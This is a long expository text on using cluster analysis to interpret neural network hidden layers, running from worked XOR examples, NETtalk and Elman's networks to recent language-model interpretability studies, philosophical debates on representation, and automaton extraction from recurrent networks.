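In k-means, the researcher fixes the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It tries to minimise

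Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²,

where c(x) is the centre nearest to the point x. It can stop at a poor solution if the centres start in the wrong places, and it returns k groups even when the points have no natural divisions.

### Clusters and trees for the XOR networks

Cluster analysis gives different overviews of the two XOR networks, although their outputs agree. The networks are small enough to cluster by hand. Here 01 stands for the input (0, 1), and so on, to distinguish inputs from hidden points. Network A maps 00 and 11 to the hidden point (0, 0), 01 to (0, 1) and 10 to (1, 0), so its groups are {00, 11}, {01} and {10}. Network B maps 00 to (0, 0), both 01 and 10 to (1, 0), and 11 to (2, 1), so its groups are {00}, {01, 10} and {11}.

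With Euclidean distance and complete linkage, Network B's tree has three joins:

1. The inputs 01 and 10 join at distance 0, because they share a point.
2. The input 00 joins them at distance 1.
3. The input 11 joins last, at √5, or about 2.24, which is its distance from 00, the farthest member of the group.

Single linkage would put the last join at √2 (about 1.41), and average linkage would put it at about 1.69. The order of the joins is the same here, but the linkage rule can change the order too in larger sets of points.

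Network A's tree contains a tie. After 00 and 11 join at 0, both 01 and 10 lie at distance 1 from the pair. The software has to merge one of them first, and the other then joins at √2. Someone who saw only the finished tree might think the network places one of them closer to the pair than the other, when the difference comes from how the software breaks ties.

A different distance measure would give a different overview of B. The hidden vectors for 01 and 11 point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, so cosine distance puts a count of one close to a count of two. Cosine distance is undefined for 00, whose hidden vector (0, 0) has no direction.

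The groups k-means finds depend on the starting centres. If we ask for two groups in Network B and start the centres at the points for 00 and 11, the algorithm returns {00, 01, 10} and {11}, with a total squared distance of 0.67. If we start them at the points for 00 and 01, it stops at {00} and {01, 10, 11}, with a total of 1.33. Neither grouping matches the outputs.

### NETtalk

The classic application of the method is to NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave the network a window of seven letters and trained it to produce the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, for the middle one. Each position in the window had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output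 units. Of these, 21 stood for features of articulation, such as voicing or the position of the sound in the mouth, and five for stress and syllable boundaries.

The network they analysed got 95% of phonemes right on 1,000 common words. They first looked at its hidden units one by one and found that about 20% were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity, so listing a single job for each unit would not have described the layer.

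They then looked at the layer as a whole. A letter can have several sounds, and a sound can have several spellings, so they averaged the hidden activations for each letter-to-sound pair, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. They clustered the vectors using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Within the vowels, pairs were grouped mainly by letter, so those with the same written vowel tended to lie together even when they sounded different. The consonants followed a mixed pattern that depended more on similarity of sound. The split between vowels and consonants was consistent with the network's mistakes, since a well-trained network rarely confused the two. But part of that split came from the output code, which described vowels by their height and consonants by types such as "stop" and "nasal",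 so the training targets for the two kinds of sound differed from the start.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units in different networks that did the same job. Yet all three trees had the same hierarchy, with some differences in the details. This is good evidence that the overview did not depend on the particular starting weights, although they compared only three networks and gave no numerical measure of how closely the trees agreed.

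Another analysis from the same year had a different result below the main split. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, trained a version of the network with one output unit for each phoneme, so its output code had no articulatory features. Rosenberg then ran it on 1,000 new words and averaged the hidden activations for each phoneme over all its spellings, leaving out the network's mistakes.

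| | Sejnowski and Rosenberg | Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 79 letter-to-sound pairs | 48 phonemes |
| Distance | Euclidean | 1 − r |
| Linkage | Complete | Average |
| Output code | Articulatory features | One unit per phoneme |
| Main split | Vowels and consonants | Vowels and consonants, with two exceptions |
| Vowels group by | Letter | Position of the tongue |
| Consonants group by | Mostly sound | Usual letter |

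The main split remained when the output code changed, so the code cannot be the whole reason for it. The finer pattern reversed, and the linkage rule was not the cause, because Rosenberg got similar results with complete linkage. Averaging probably explains the reversal for vowels, because a vector for one letter-to-sound pair preserves the letter, while a vector for a vowel phoneme mixes many spellings. The output code may explain the reversal for consonants, because only the first version had similar targets for similar sounds. Several things changed at once, so the comparison cannot confirm or rule out either explanation.

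Rosenberg's vowel groups also show how hard it is to label a cluster. The vowels separated into front and back, then into high and low, as in a phonetics textbook, although nothing in the network's input or output described the tongue. Rosenberg then found much of this pattern in English spelling, where vowels made with similar tongue positions tend to share letters. "Tongue position" is therefore an accurate label for the groups, but the network may have formed them from spelling alone.

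### Elman's word-prediction network

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) used cluster analysis on a network that reads one word at a time and predicts the next. Its 150 hidden units receive the current word and a copy of their own previous activations, so their activity also depends on earlier words. Elman trained the network on 10,000 sentences of two or three words, built from 29 words and a few templates, such as a human noun, a form of "eat" and a food. He coded each word as a list of 31 digits, with a single 1 and the rest 0s. Any two words were therefore equally far apart at the input, so groups in the hidden layer could not come from similar codes.

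After training, Elman ran the sentences through the network once more, recorded 27,354 activation vectors, and averaged them into one vector per word. Cluster analysis then grouped these vectors into a tree, which divided the words into verbs and nouns. The verbs split according to whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split further into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns into groups such as food and breakable things.

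Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging could produce such a tree without any learning. The hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow the same kinds of words. If "cookie" and "sandwich" both come after "eat", their average vectors will be similar even in an untrained network. Elman responded by clustering all the individual vectors. The resulting tree had the same structure, and no occurrence of any word fell within another word's branch. The tree was therefore not produced solely by averaging before the analysis. This result is weaker evidence that training produced the word classes, since an untrained network also receives a distinct code for each word along with the context. Clustering the same network's activations before training would test this more directly.

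Another of Elman's tests shows how much the context contributes. Elman replaced "man" throughout a new set of sentences with "zog", a word whose code the network had never received, and ran them without further training. In the new tree, "zog" took the place that "man" had held. Since the network had learned nothing about "zog", this placement must have come from the words before it.

The clusters of single occurrences of a word also received two different labels. Elman found that occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence tended to cluster together, as did those at the end, and attributed this to the words that came before. *On the Nature of Connectionist Conceptualizations and Connectionist Explanations* (Yap and Shirai, 1994) describes the same clusters as a distinction between subjects and objects. In Elman's sentences, the first noun is always the subject and a final noun after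 a verb is always the object, so the clusters cannot show which label is better. To compare the labels, one could use sentences in which a noun's position does not determine its role.

### Bullinaria's comparison of techniques

Seven years after the NETtalk study, Bullinaria's *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* tried five ways of examining the hidden layer of a similar network. The network had 300 hidden units and pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly.

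| Technique | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | Builds a tree from distances | Sensible groups of sounds, but some words in misleading places |
| Principal component analysis | Keeps the directions in which the points vary most | The first three directions held only 24% of the variation |
| Multidimensional scaling | Draws a map that keeps the order of the distances | Worked well for 65 averages, less well for many single words |
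| Discriminant analysis | Finds the direction that best separates groups chosen in advance | With 160 points, separated even random groups perfectly |
| Output-weight projection | Measures the points along the network's own output weights | Matched the network's outputs by construction |

The tree for averages over letter-to-sound pairs looked much like NETtalk's, with vowels, consonants and silent letters in separate regions. But the tree for individual words placed irregular words near words that look like them, even though the network pronounced the irregular words correctly. "Pint" lay beside "tint", which has a different vowel sound, and "give" lay beside "gibe".

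Bullinaria gives two reasons. First, the distances were nearly equal, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 among the averages, so small differences decided which points joined first. Second, the network does not use Euclidean distance. Its output weights pick out particular directions in the hidden space, and two points can be close overall but far apart in the one direction that determines a vowel. Points can also be far apart overall but have the same output. In both XOR networks, this is true of the two inputs whose hidden points are farthest apart, which are 00 and 11 in Network B.

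Bullinaria preferred output-weight projection and concluded that the other techniques were not reliable for this network. That conclusion seems fair for single words but too harsh for the broad groups, which came out as expected. But output-weight projection works directly only for the last hidden layer, and it shows how the points relate to outputs the researcher already knows about, whereas clustering can reveal a grouping that nobody was looking for.

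### Clustering in current language models

Clustering a language model's vectors involves the same choices on a much larger scale. A hierarchical method normally compares every pair of points. Elman's 27,354 vectors form about 374 million pairs, and four million vectors form about eight trillion. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* that hierarchical clustering tends to produce coherent groups but needs too much memory for large datasets, while k-means handles large datasets but may produce less coherent groups. Their method learns a fixed set of representative vectors, and its computing requirements are close to those of k-means.

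Researchers can keep the tree manageable by sampling. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that drops words occurring fewer than five times, takes up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word, and uses Ward's rule to form 400 clusters. With k-means, researchers can include far more occurrences. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) sorts 3,894,453 tokens from 3,000 documents into 64 clusters and then into 12 larger groups.

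Labelling the clusters is now a large task in itself. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) compares clusters with known syntactic categories and counts a match when enough tokens overlap. It also reports 500 clusters that annotators labelled using each cluster's tokens and example code. The study with 64 clusters gives a language model excerpts from each cluster and asks for names that contrast with those of neighbouring clusters. A model will normally supply a name when asked, so a fluent name is not evidence that the cluster has a single meaning.

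*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses k-means to group sentences from the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, into 12 clusters. The clusters matched poorly with separate annotations of what each sentence does in the reasoning, with a normalised mutual information of only 0.131 (0 means the groupings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical). The study therefore refers to its clusters by number instead of naming them. It also tried HDBSCAN, which forms groups only where points are densely packed. HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences outside any group, which suggests that k-means had divided a fairly continuous cloud of points.

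### Emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A detailed recent example is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". The researchers had the model write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They then recorded the model's residual stream, the running list of values that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to, as it processed the stories. For most analyses they used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

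They turned the recordings into one vector per emotion by averaging within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaging over the stories for that emotion. They subtracted the mean over all emotions from each result to remove what the stories had in common. They also removed the main directions in which the model's activations varied on emotionally neutral text.

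Fear had high cosine similarity to anxiety, and sadness to grief, while opposites such as joy and sadness had negative similarity. Sofroniew and colleagues tried k-means with several values of k and reported the result for k = 10. One cluster contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the clusters. It had also written the stories and produced the activations, so the agreement among the stories, activations and names partly reflects the model's consistency with itself.

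Human ratings provided a more independent check. The direction in which the vectors varied most correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are, and the next direction correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. The similarities between emotions were also fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since they expected that a much simpler model of word meanings might reveal similar structure. They treated the clusters as a sanity check before intervening on the vectors to test whether they affect behaviour.

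*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on an open model, Gemma 2 27B, following the published procedure with a new set of 205,200 stories from Claude. The ten clusters formed similar families of emotions, but about a third of the assignments changed when Hollowell changed the random seed. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.686 between runs. The broad families are therefore much safer to report than the cluster assigned to any particular word.

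The choice of stories also matters. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each write a set of stories, and ran both models on both sets. With Apertus's stories, the best correlation between the second direction and arousal was 0.17 in one model and 0.21 in the other. With Gemma's stories, it was 0.45 and 0.41.

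The first direction's correlation with pleasantness also depended on the layer. In Apertus, it was near zero in the first half of the network but passed 0.6 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, with the stories written by Apertus, it peaked early and fell to near zero by layer 18 of 42. The overall arrangement of Gemma's points changed much less, so clusters based on all the distances between them might have been more stable than this one direction.

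In other tasks, clusters can appear from one layer to the next. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) examined five models answering multiple-choice science questions and grouped their activation vectors by the correct answer. It measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group and ranges from −1 to 1. The scores were between −0.02 and 0.04 at one layer, which means almost no separation, but rose substantially at the next. Someone who clustered only the earlier layer could have concluded that the models did not separate the answers at all.

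Hollowell also tested whether simpler representations would show the same clusters. Gemma's token embeddings, which no layer has processed, already contained much of the structure. They had similar families and neighbours, and their correlation with pleasantness was 0.48, compared with 0.72 at the layer two thirds of the way through. Arousal was the exception, as its correlation rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at that layer. Much of the overview therefore describes what the token embeddings already encode, and only a comparison with them shows what the layers have added.

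## What an overview from clusters explains and what it leaves out

A processing overview is based on a network's internal activations, so it can distinguish networks whose outputs agree, as it did with Networks A and B. It can also rule out some computations in later layers. Network B produces the same activation vector for the inputs 01 and 10, so nothing after the hidden layer can depend on which bit was 1. A later step in Network A still could, because the two inputs produce different vectors there.

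This inference requires identical vectors. If they are only close, a later layer with large weights can separate them again, so a cluster of near neighbours is weaker evidence that the network ignores the differences among them. In a transformer, these differences may also reach the output through the vectors of other words.

### Clusters as a competence theory

Philosophers became interested in cluster analysis soon after NETtalk because it seemed to offer a description between behaviour and algorithm. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (Clark, 1990) describes a competence model as the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. Such a model specifies more than the mapping from inputs to outputs but less than a particular algorithm, so it picks out a class of algorithms that share some properties. A grammar, for example, describes the structure of a language's sentences but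 not the steps by which a speaker produces one. Using an older term for neural network research, Clark called a fully interpreted cluster analysis "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory" (quoted in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton, 1994).

The comparison suits Network B. Its three groups, {00}, {01, 10} and {11}, show that the hidden layer keeps the number of inputs that are 1 but not which ones they are, and more than one algorithm does that.

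However, the analogy is only partial. According to Clark, classical cognitive science expects a system's processing to draw on explicit or tacit knowledge of the competence theory. On the standard connectionist view, the theory describes an idealised subset of the network's behaviour, and the network doesn't use such knowledge to produce it. A tree with branches for nouns and verbs could then describe Elman's network correctly even if no step in the network uses those categories.

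### Why clusters might carry content

The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes a stronger claim. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues that clusters are a network's vehicles of content, the internal items that stand for something, as printed words do on a page. Other writers had usually given this role to single hidden units. Shea objects that the inputs that activate one unit often have nothing simple in common, and that the units of different networks rarely match. In Shea's view, a good description of the vehicles should:

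- leave out particular activation patterns and weights;
- capture a property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task;
- apply to other networks trained on the same problem;
- help to explain why the network gives correct outputs for inputs outside its training set.

The argument depends mostly on the last requirement. Many trained networks are right about new inputs, which they couldn't be expected to be if they had merely stored their training examples. Shea's explanation is that a new input lands in the same cluster as some training inputs because it shares a property with them that matters for the task. For instance, a letter in an unfamiliar word might land among NETtalk's vowels because it stands for a vowel. If a network meets these conditions, Shea says, the cluster represents the shared property. It can also misrepresent, as when a letter that stands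 for a consonant lands among the vowels. The network has then misclassified the letter, and its output will usually be wrong too.

Shea explains failures in the same way. In one unpublished case, researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it failed badly on a new batch. All the training pictures with tanks were taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to respond to the light, which the tank pictures shared, instead of to the tanks.

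An overview from clusters explains something that a list of outputs cannot, but it doesn't fully explain the mechanism. Saying that a cluster tracks vowels identifies a property without describing how the earlier weights detect it or what the later weights do with the result. A rival explanation for success on new inputs is that their codes are so similar to those of training inputs that almost any smooth function would give similar outputs. Shea requires the new codes to differ from the old ones, but a tiny difference would satisfy that requirement.

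### Similar distances in different networks

Shea's third requirement is that the description apply to more than one network. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore doubted that anyone could tell whether two networks represent things in the same way if their activation spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that one can compare distances instead of coordinates. For m inputs, a layer has m(m − 1)/2 distances between pairs of activation vectors. Laakso and Cottrell listed these distances in the same order for two networks and correlated the two lists. The result doesn't depend on the number of units, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either space leaves it unchanged.

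Laakso and Cottrell's networks sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which gives 196,251 pairwise distances per network. In the first experiment, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units, on each of four codes for the samples. Three codes were different ways of writing the same 12 measurements of light. The fourth was a three-digit serial number, which still carried some information because the samples were in colour order. The distances always correlated above 0.87 between networks trained on the same code, and above 0.8 between networks trained on different measurement codes.

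The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the measurement codes were already similar before any network processed them. Two correlated at nearly 1, and the third correlated with both at about 0.6.

The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using the measurements and a serial-number code. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each code. The hidden layers correlated much less with their own inputs (0.232 for the measurements and 0.333 for the serial numbers), so the networks had rearranged the samples, and in nearly the same way whatever their size. But the correlation between networks trained on different codes was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. Their evidence is therefore weaker for networks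 with different inputs than for networks of different sizes, where it is strong.

Equal outputs alone do not guarantee such agreement, as the XOR networks show. For the pairs 00–01, 00–10, 00–11, 01–10, 01–11 and 10–11, the distances are

Network A: 1, 1, 0, 1.41, 1, 1

Network B: 1, 1, 2.24, 0, 1.41, 1.41.

The correlation between these lists is −0.89.

A correlation can also be high despite a large disagreement. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiments with consistent results, then trained networks to recognise people in photographs. Townsend compared the distances between all the images, and also the distances between the average vectors for each person.

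| Hidden units | Photographs | Correlation, all images | Correlation, averages per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 people, 8 images each | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 15 people, 11 images each | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 | 10 people, 8 images each | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 25 | 15 people, 11 images each | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks look alike in the third column but have almost nothing in common in the fourth. This is probably because every successful network places images of the same person closer together than images of different people, which is enough to produce a high overall correlation. The networks then differ in which people they place near each other. For these smaller networks, one could safely report that the hidden layer separates people, but not that it represents two particular people as similar.

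### The network or its training data

Thornton questioned whether cluster analysis describes networks, because Finch and Chater had obtained similar trees without a network. They counted how often other words appeared within two places of each common word in a large body of text from electronic discussion groups, then clustered the words that had similar counts. The groups corresponded closely to known grammatical and semantic categories, and in some cases they improved on Elman's. Thornton concluded that analyses such as Elman's primarily reveal the statistics of the training environment rather than anything about the network.

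Thornton is right that meaningful groups are weak evidence of sophisticated processing. A branch for animals may show only that the network has registered which words occur near which others. That is still a fact about the network, since it might have failed to register these statistics. Finch and Chater inferred that networks like Elman's successfully sample them. Thornton accepts that this is a theory of what the network computes, though one that doesn't explain how.

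The training data don't always determine the tree either. Networks A and B solve the same problem on the same four inputs, but their trees differ. Finch and Chater showed that word statistics are enough to produce a tree like Elman's, but not whether another network that predicted the same words equally well would have the same tree.

### Groups without operations

A different objection is that the groups may be real but explain nothing. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in 1997 that connectionist representations "do not earn their explanatory keep", and that explanations of networks would lose nothing without them. In Network B, for example, the output unit multiplies the two hidden values by 1 and −2 and adds the results. This arithmetic accounts for every output without reference to which cluster a vector belongs to.

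*The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science* (2003) distinguishes what a possible explanation needs from what the true explanation needs. There is always a possible explanation of what a system does that leaves out internal representations, whether or not the system is a neural network. The true explanation quite likely does need them, but the form of the explanation cannot establish this. If that is right, we need experiments to find out whether a cluster belongs in the true explanation of a particular network. Shea argues that an explanation in terms of a network's arithmetic is too specific to that network to show what networks with different weights have in common.

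Shea also compares clusters to the voltage ranges in a digital computer. A circuit might treat any voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts as a 0, so a description of the program can ignore the exact voltage. Shea admits that the analogy is inexact, because later layers may respond to a vector's position within its cluster. This seriously limits the analogy, since the circuit discards differences within a range, but a network passes on exact values, and only its later weights determine which differences matter.

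Shea's reason for grouping by distance is that closeness is the only thing that guarantees similar treatment by the next layer whatever its weights. For a single output unit without a non-linear function, such as Network B's, this is easy to check. If the unit has weights w, its outputs for two hidden vectors p and q differ by

w · (p − q),

which shrinks to 0 as p approaches q. But a trained network has one particular set of weights and, as Bullinaria pointed out, these can make distance a poor guide to the output.

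That happens in Network B. The top split of its tree separates {11} from {00, 01, 10}, but its output separates {01, 10} from {00, 11}. The output weights are (1, −2). Moving from the hidden point for 00 to the point for 11 adds (2, 1), which changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0. Moving from 00 to 01 adds (1, 0), which is less than half as far but changes the output by 1.

The same hidden layer could serve other tasks. If the output is h2, the network computes AND, which returns 1 only for 11. If the output is h1 − h2, it computes OR, which returns 0 only for 00. All three networks have the same clusters and the same tree, whose top split happens to fit AND. As *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains, a full set of distances captures what information is available in any linear projection of the activations, provided the noise is equal in all directions. The distances don't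 show which of that information the network uses.

### Similar geometry from different features

Neuroscientists compare brains with networks using representational similarity analysis, a method much like Laakso and Cottrell's. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether a high correlation between two systems' sets of distances shows that the systems work in similar ways.

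They began with two artificial systems. In one, the similarity of two items depended on the straight-line distance between their inputs, and in the other, only on the angle between them. On one set of inputs, distance and angle happened to rise and fall together, so the systems' geometries were highly correlated. On another set from the same population, the correlation was low, although neither system had changed.

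Next, Dujmović and colleagues trained copies of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on small pictures in ten categories. One copy learned from ordinary pictures. For another, they added a single pixel to every picture, whose position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the first network. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, classifying pictures perfectly with it and little better than chance without it. The first network's accuracy was the same either way.

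When both networks processed pictures with the pixel, their geometries were about as similar as those of two normally trained networks. Without the pixel, the similarity was low. It was also much lower for networks trained with pixels in positions unrelated to the first network's geometry. Two networks can therefore arrange the same pictures in nearly the same way even when one uses their content and the other uses a single pixel. Dujmović and colleagues repeated the test with recordings from a visual area of the macaque brain. A network that relied on a small added patch matched the geometry of these recordings as well as a normally trained network did.

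The pixels in these experiments were placed deliberately, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories can have a similar effect. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a network that used only shape and one that used only texture might arrange them similarly. This is a good reason to expect such coincidences, although the pixel experiments themselves show only that they can happen.

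The choice of similarity measure is another difficulty. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures match up different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and that nothing determines which measure is relevant to object recognition.

### Controls

Some of these criticisms can be answered in practice, for example by comparing the hidden layer with the raw inputs, much as Hollowell did with Gemma's token embeddings. Laakso and Cottrell also made this comparison, and the low correlations they found between inputs and hidden layers are the best evidence that their networks did more than copy the inputs. Trees of the raw measurements mixed greens with other colours, while trees of the hidden vectors grouped the colours as people would.

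The baseline for a network's cluster tree has to suit the network's task. Clustering Elman's input codes would reveal no groups, because the codes were all equally far apart. A fairer baseline for a word-prediction network is a tree built from counts of neighbouring words, like Finch and Chater's, because those counts include context that the network also receives. Any groups that appear only in the network's tree would need an explanation beyond those counts.

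A second control is to cluster the activations of an untrained network with the same design, ideally using several sets of random weights. If the groups are already there, training did not create them, although later layers may still have learned to use them. If the groups appear only after training, the design and inputs alone cannot explain them. A related test keeps the inputs but changes the task. Townsend trained networks on three aspects of colour using the same kind of light measurements, and found that the arrangement of the hidden vectors depended on the task. Input statistics alone could not have produced that difference, but the targets, which are also part of the training data, could have.

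Changing the test inputs can separate features that normally occur together, as removing the pixel did in the VGG-16 experiment. The later paper *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) calls for more studies that manipulate images in this way, with a theory to guide the changes.

None of these controls shows whether later layers use a grouping. To find out, researchers have to move an activation vector from one group towards another and check whether the output changes as the grouping implies. Changing only one part or one direction is more informative than swapping a whole layer's values, which would only test the outputs again.

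A fourth XOR network shows why this step is necessary. Network D has

h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = 1 − h1 − h2.

Network A starts from 1 and subtracts the absolute difference between 1 and the sum of the inputs. Network B starts from the sum and subtracts twice any excess over 1. The two networks have the same outputs whenever the sum is 0 or more, and they sort the binary inputs into the same three groups. The distances between their hidden activations correlate at 0.93, about as closely as those of Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks.

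An overview therefore captures differences that comparing outputs would miss, since it separates Network A from Network B. But it doesn't establish a mechanism, since it gives Networks B and D the same groups even though they respond differently to a single swap. If both run on (0, 1) but h1 takes the value it has on (1, 1), Network B returns 2 and Network D returns 1.

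## From clusters to the steps of an algorithm

Networks B and D put the inputs into the same groups but compute differently. This is possible because the groups don't specify the operations a network performs. An algorithm also needs rules for moving from one group to the next. These rules are easiest to look for in a recurrent network, such as Elman's word-prediction network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds its hidden activations back into itself. The hidden layer repeats the same calculation at every step, so researchers can treat each cluster of activation vectors as a state and record which state follows which.

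This adds three steps to an ordinary cluster analysis:

1. Run the network on many sequences and note the cluster of the hidden vector before and after each symbol.
2. For each pairing of a state with a symbol, count how often each state comes next.
3. Check whether the state and the symbol together always give the same next state, and whether each state always goes with the same output.

If c(h) is the cluster that contains the hidden vector h, the third step asks whether some function δ satisfies

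c(h after the symbol) = δ(c(h before the symbol), symbol)

every time. If so, the clusters and δ form a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states whose next state depends only on its current state and the current symbol.

Clusters can match a network's outputs perfectly and still fail this test. Suppose a network accepts strings of 0s and 1s unless they contain three 0s in a row. The two clusters "accept so far" and "reject" fit its outputs, but a 0 sometimes leads from "accept so far" to "reject" and sometimes doesn't. The next state depends on how many 0s came just before, so the automaton needs separate states for none, one and two.

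### A network that tracks parity

A string of 0s and 1s has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s. A network can track parity by feeding Network A's output back in as one of its inputs. It starts with h = 0, and for each symbol x it replaces h with

ReLU(h − x) + ReLU(x − h) = |h − x|.

A 0 leaves h unchanged and a 1 flips it, so h is always 0 or 1. There are two clusters, "even" and "odd", and four transitions, which hold for every string.

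Trained networks are rarely so exact. Suppose training produced |0.9h − x| instead, and the network answers "odd" when h is above 0.5. This network classifies all 254 strings of one to seven symbols correctly. The table splits the hidden values at 0.5 and counts the network's transitions over all 256 strings of eight symbols (2,048 steps).

| State | Symbol | Next state even | Next state odd |
|---|---|---|---|
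| Even | 0 | 576 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 576 |
| Odd | 0 | 1 | 447 |
| Odd | 1 | 447 | 1 |

Two steps break the pattern, both after the string 1000000. The 1 raises h to 1, and each 0 then shrinks it by a tenth, down to 0.53. Another 0 lowers h to 0.48, and the network wrongly outputs "even". If the next digit is 1 instead, h falls to 0.52, and the network wrongly outputs "odd".

If we dismissed two steps in 2,048 as noise, we would have a correct algorithm for parity but a false account of this network, because the label "odd" leaves out how far h has shrunk, which eventually determines the answer. Rounding h to 0 or 1 after every symbol would remove the errors. The two-state automaton in effect does this rounding, so it is more accurate than the network it came from.

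### Automata from recurrent networks

Trained networks show the same pattern. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks with eight recurrent units to recognise a language defined by a random ten-state automaton. To extract an automaton, they divided each unit's range into q equal intervals, which cuts the hidden space into q⁸ boxes, or 6,561 for q = 3. They started from the box that held the initial hidden vector, fed in each symbol, and recorded which box came next, then repeated this from each new box until no more appeared. They then used a standard algorithm to merge any states that gave the same results for all further input.

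Different values of q often gave different automata that all fitted the training strings. Omlin and Giles proposed choosing the smallest. The table compares the average error of these automata with that of the networks, using 25 networks for each size of training set.

| Training strings | Test strings | Network error | Automaton error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% |
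| 1,000 | 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 300 | Up to 15 symbols | 9.74% | 3.21% |
| 300 | 1,000 symbols | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | Up to 15 symbols | 38.09% | 38.19% |

Extraction was a very good way to learn the language when the networks had enough training data, but it was less good as an account of the networks themselves. With 1,000 training strings, the networks and automata must have disagreed on at least 4.57% of the longest test strings, since their error rates differ by that much. The method also could not detect conflicts between vectors in the same box, because the first vector to reach a box represented all the others.

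Omlin and Giles attributed the networks' trouble with long strings to drifting hidden states. In a companion paper, *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), they showed how to prevent the drift by setting the weights by hand. Their analysis follows a unit that repeatedly passes its value h through an S-shaped function,

h ← 1 / (1 + e^(−H(h − 0.5))),

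where H is the strength of the weights. With H = 3, a value of 0.4 moves to 0.43, then 0.44, and ends up at 0.5, where the network can no longer tell a low value from a high one. With H = 8, it moves to 0.31, 0.18 and 0.07, back towards the low end. The behaviour changes at H = 4. A network of 101 units that they built from a 100-state automaton classified 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols without error once H exceeded 6.3. For a network like this, the automaton is a good structural approximation, because the network itself removes the differences within each state, much as Shea's digital circuit ignores small differences in voltage.

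A fixed grid, or a number of clusters chosen in advance, may be too coarse for the network. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) start with the hidden space as a single box and use conflicts with a proposed automaton to decide where to divide it. The learning algorithm L* builds this automaton from the network's classifications of chosen strings. A conflict occurs when two strings reach the same box but different states of the automaton. Some continuation must then make the automaton classify the two strings differently, so they add it to both strings and run the network on the results. If the network's classifications match the automaton's, the box is too coarse and they split it. Otherwise the automaton is wrong, and L* revises it.

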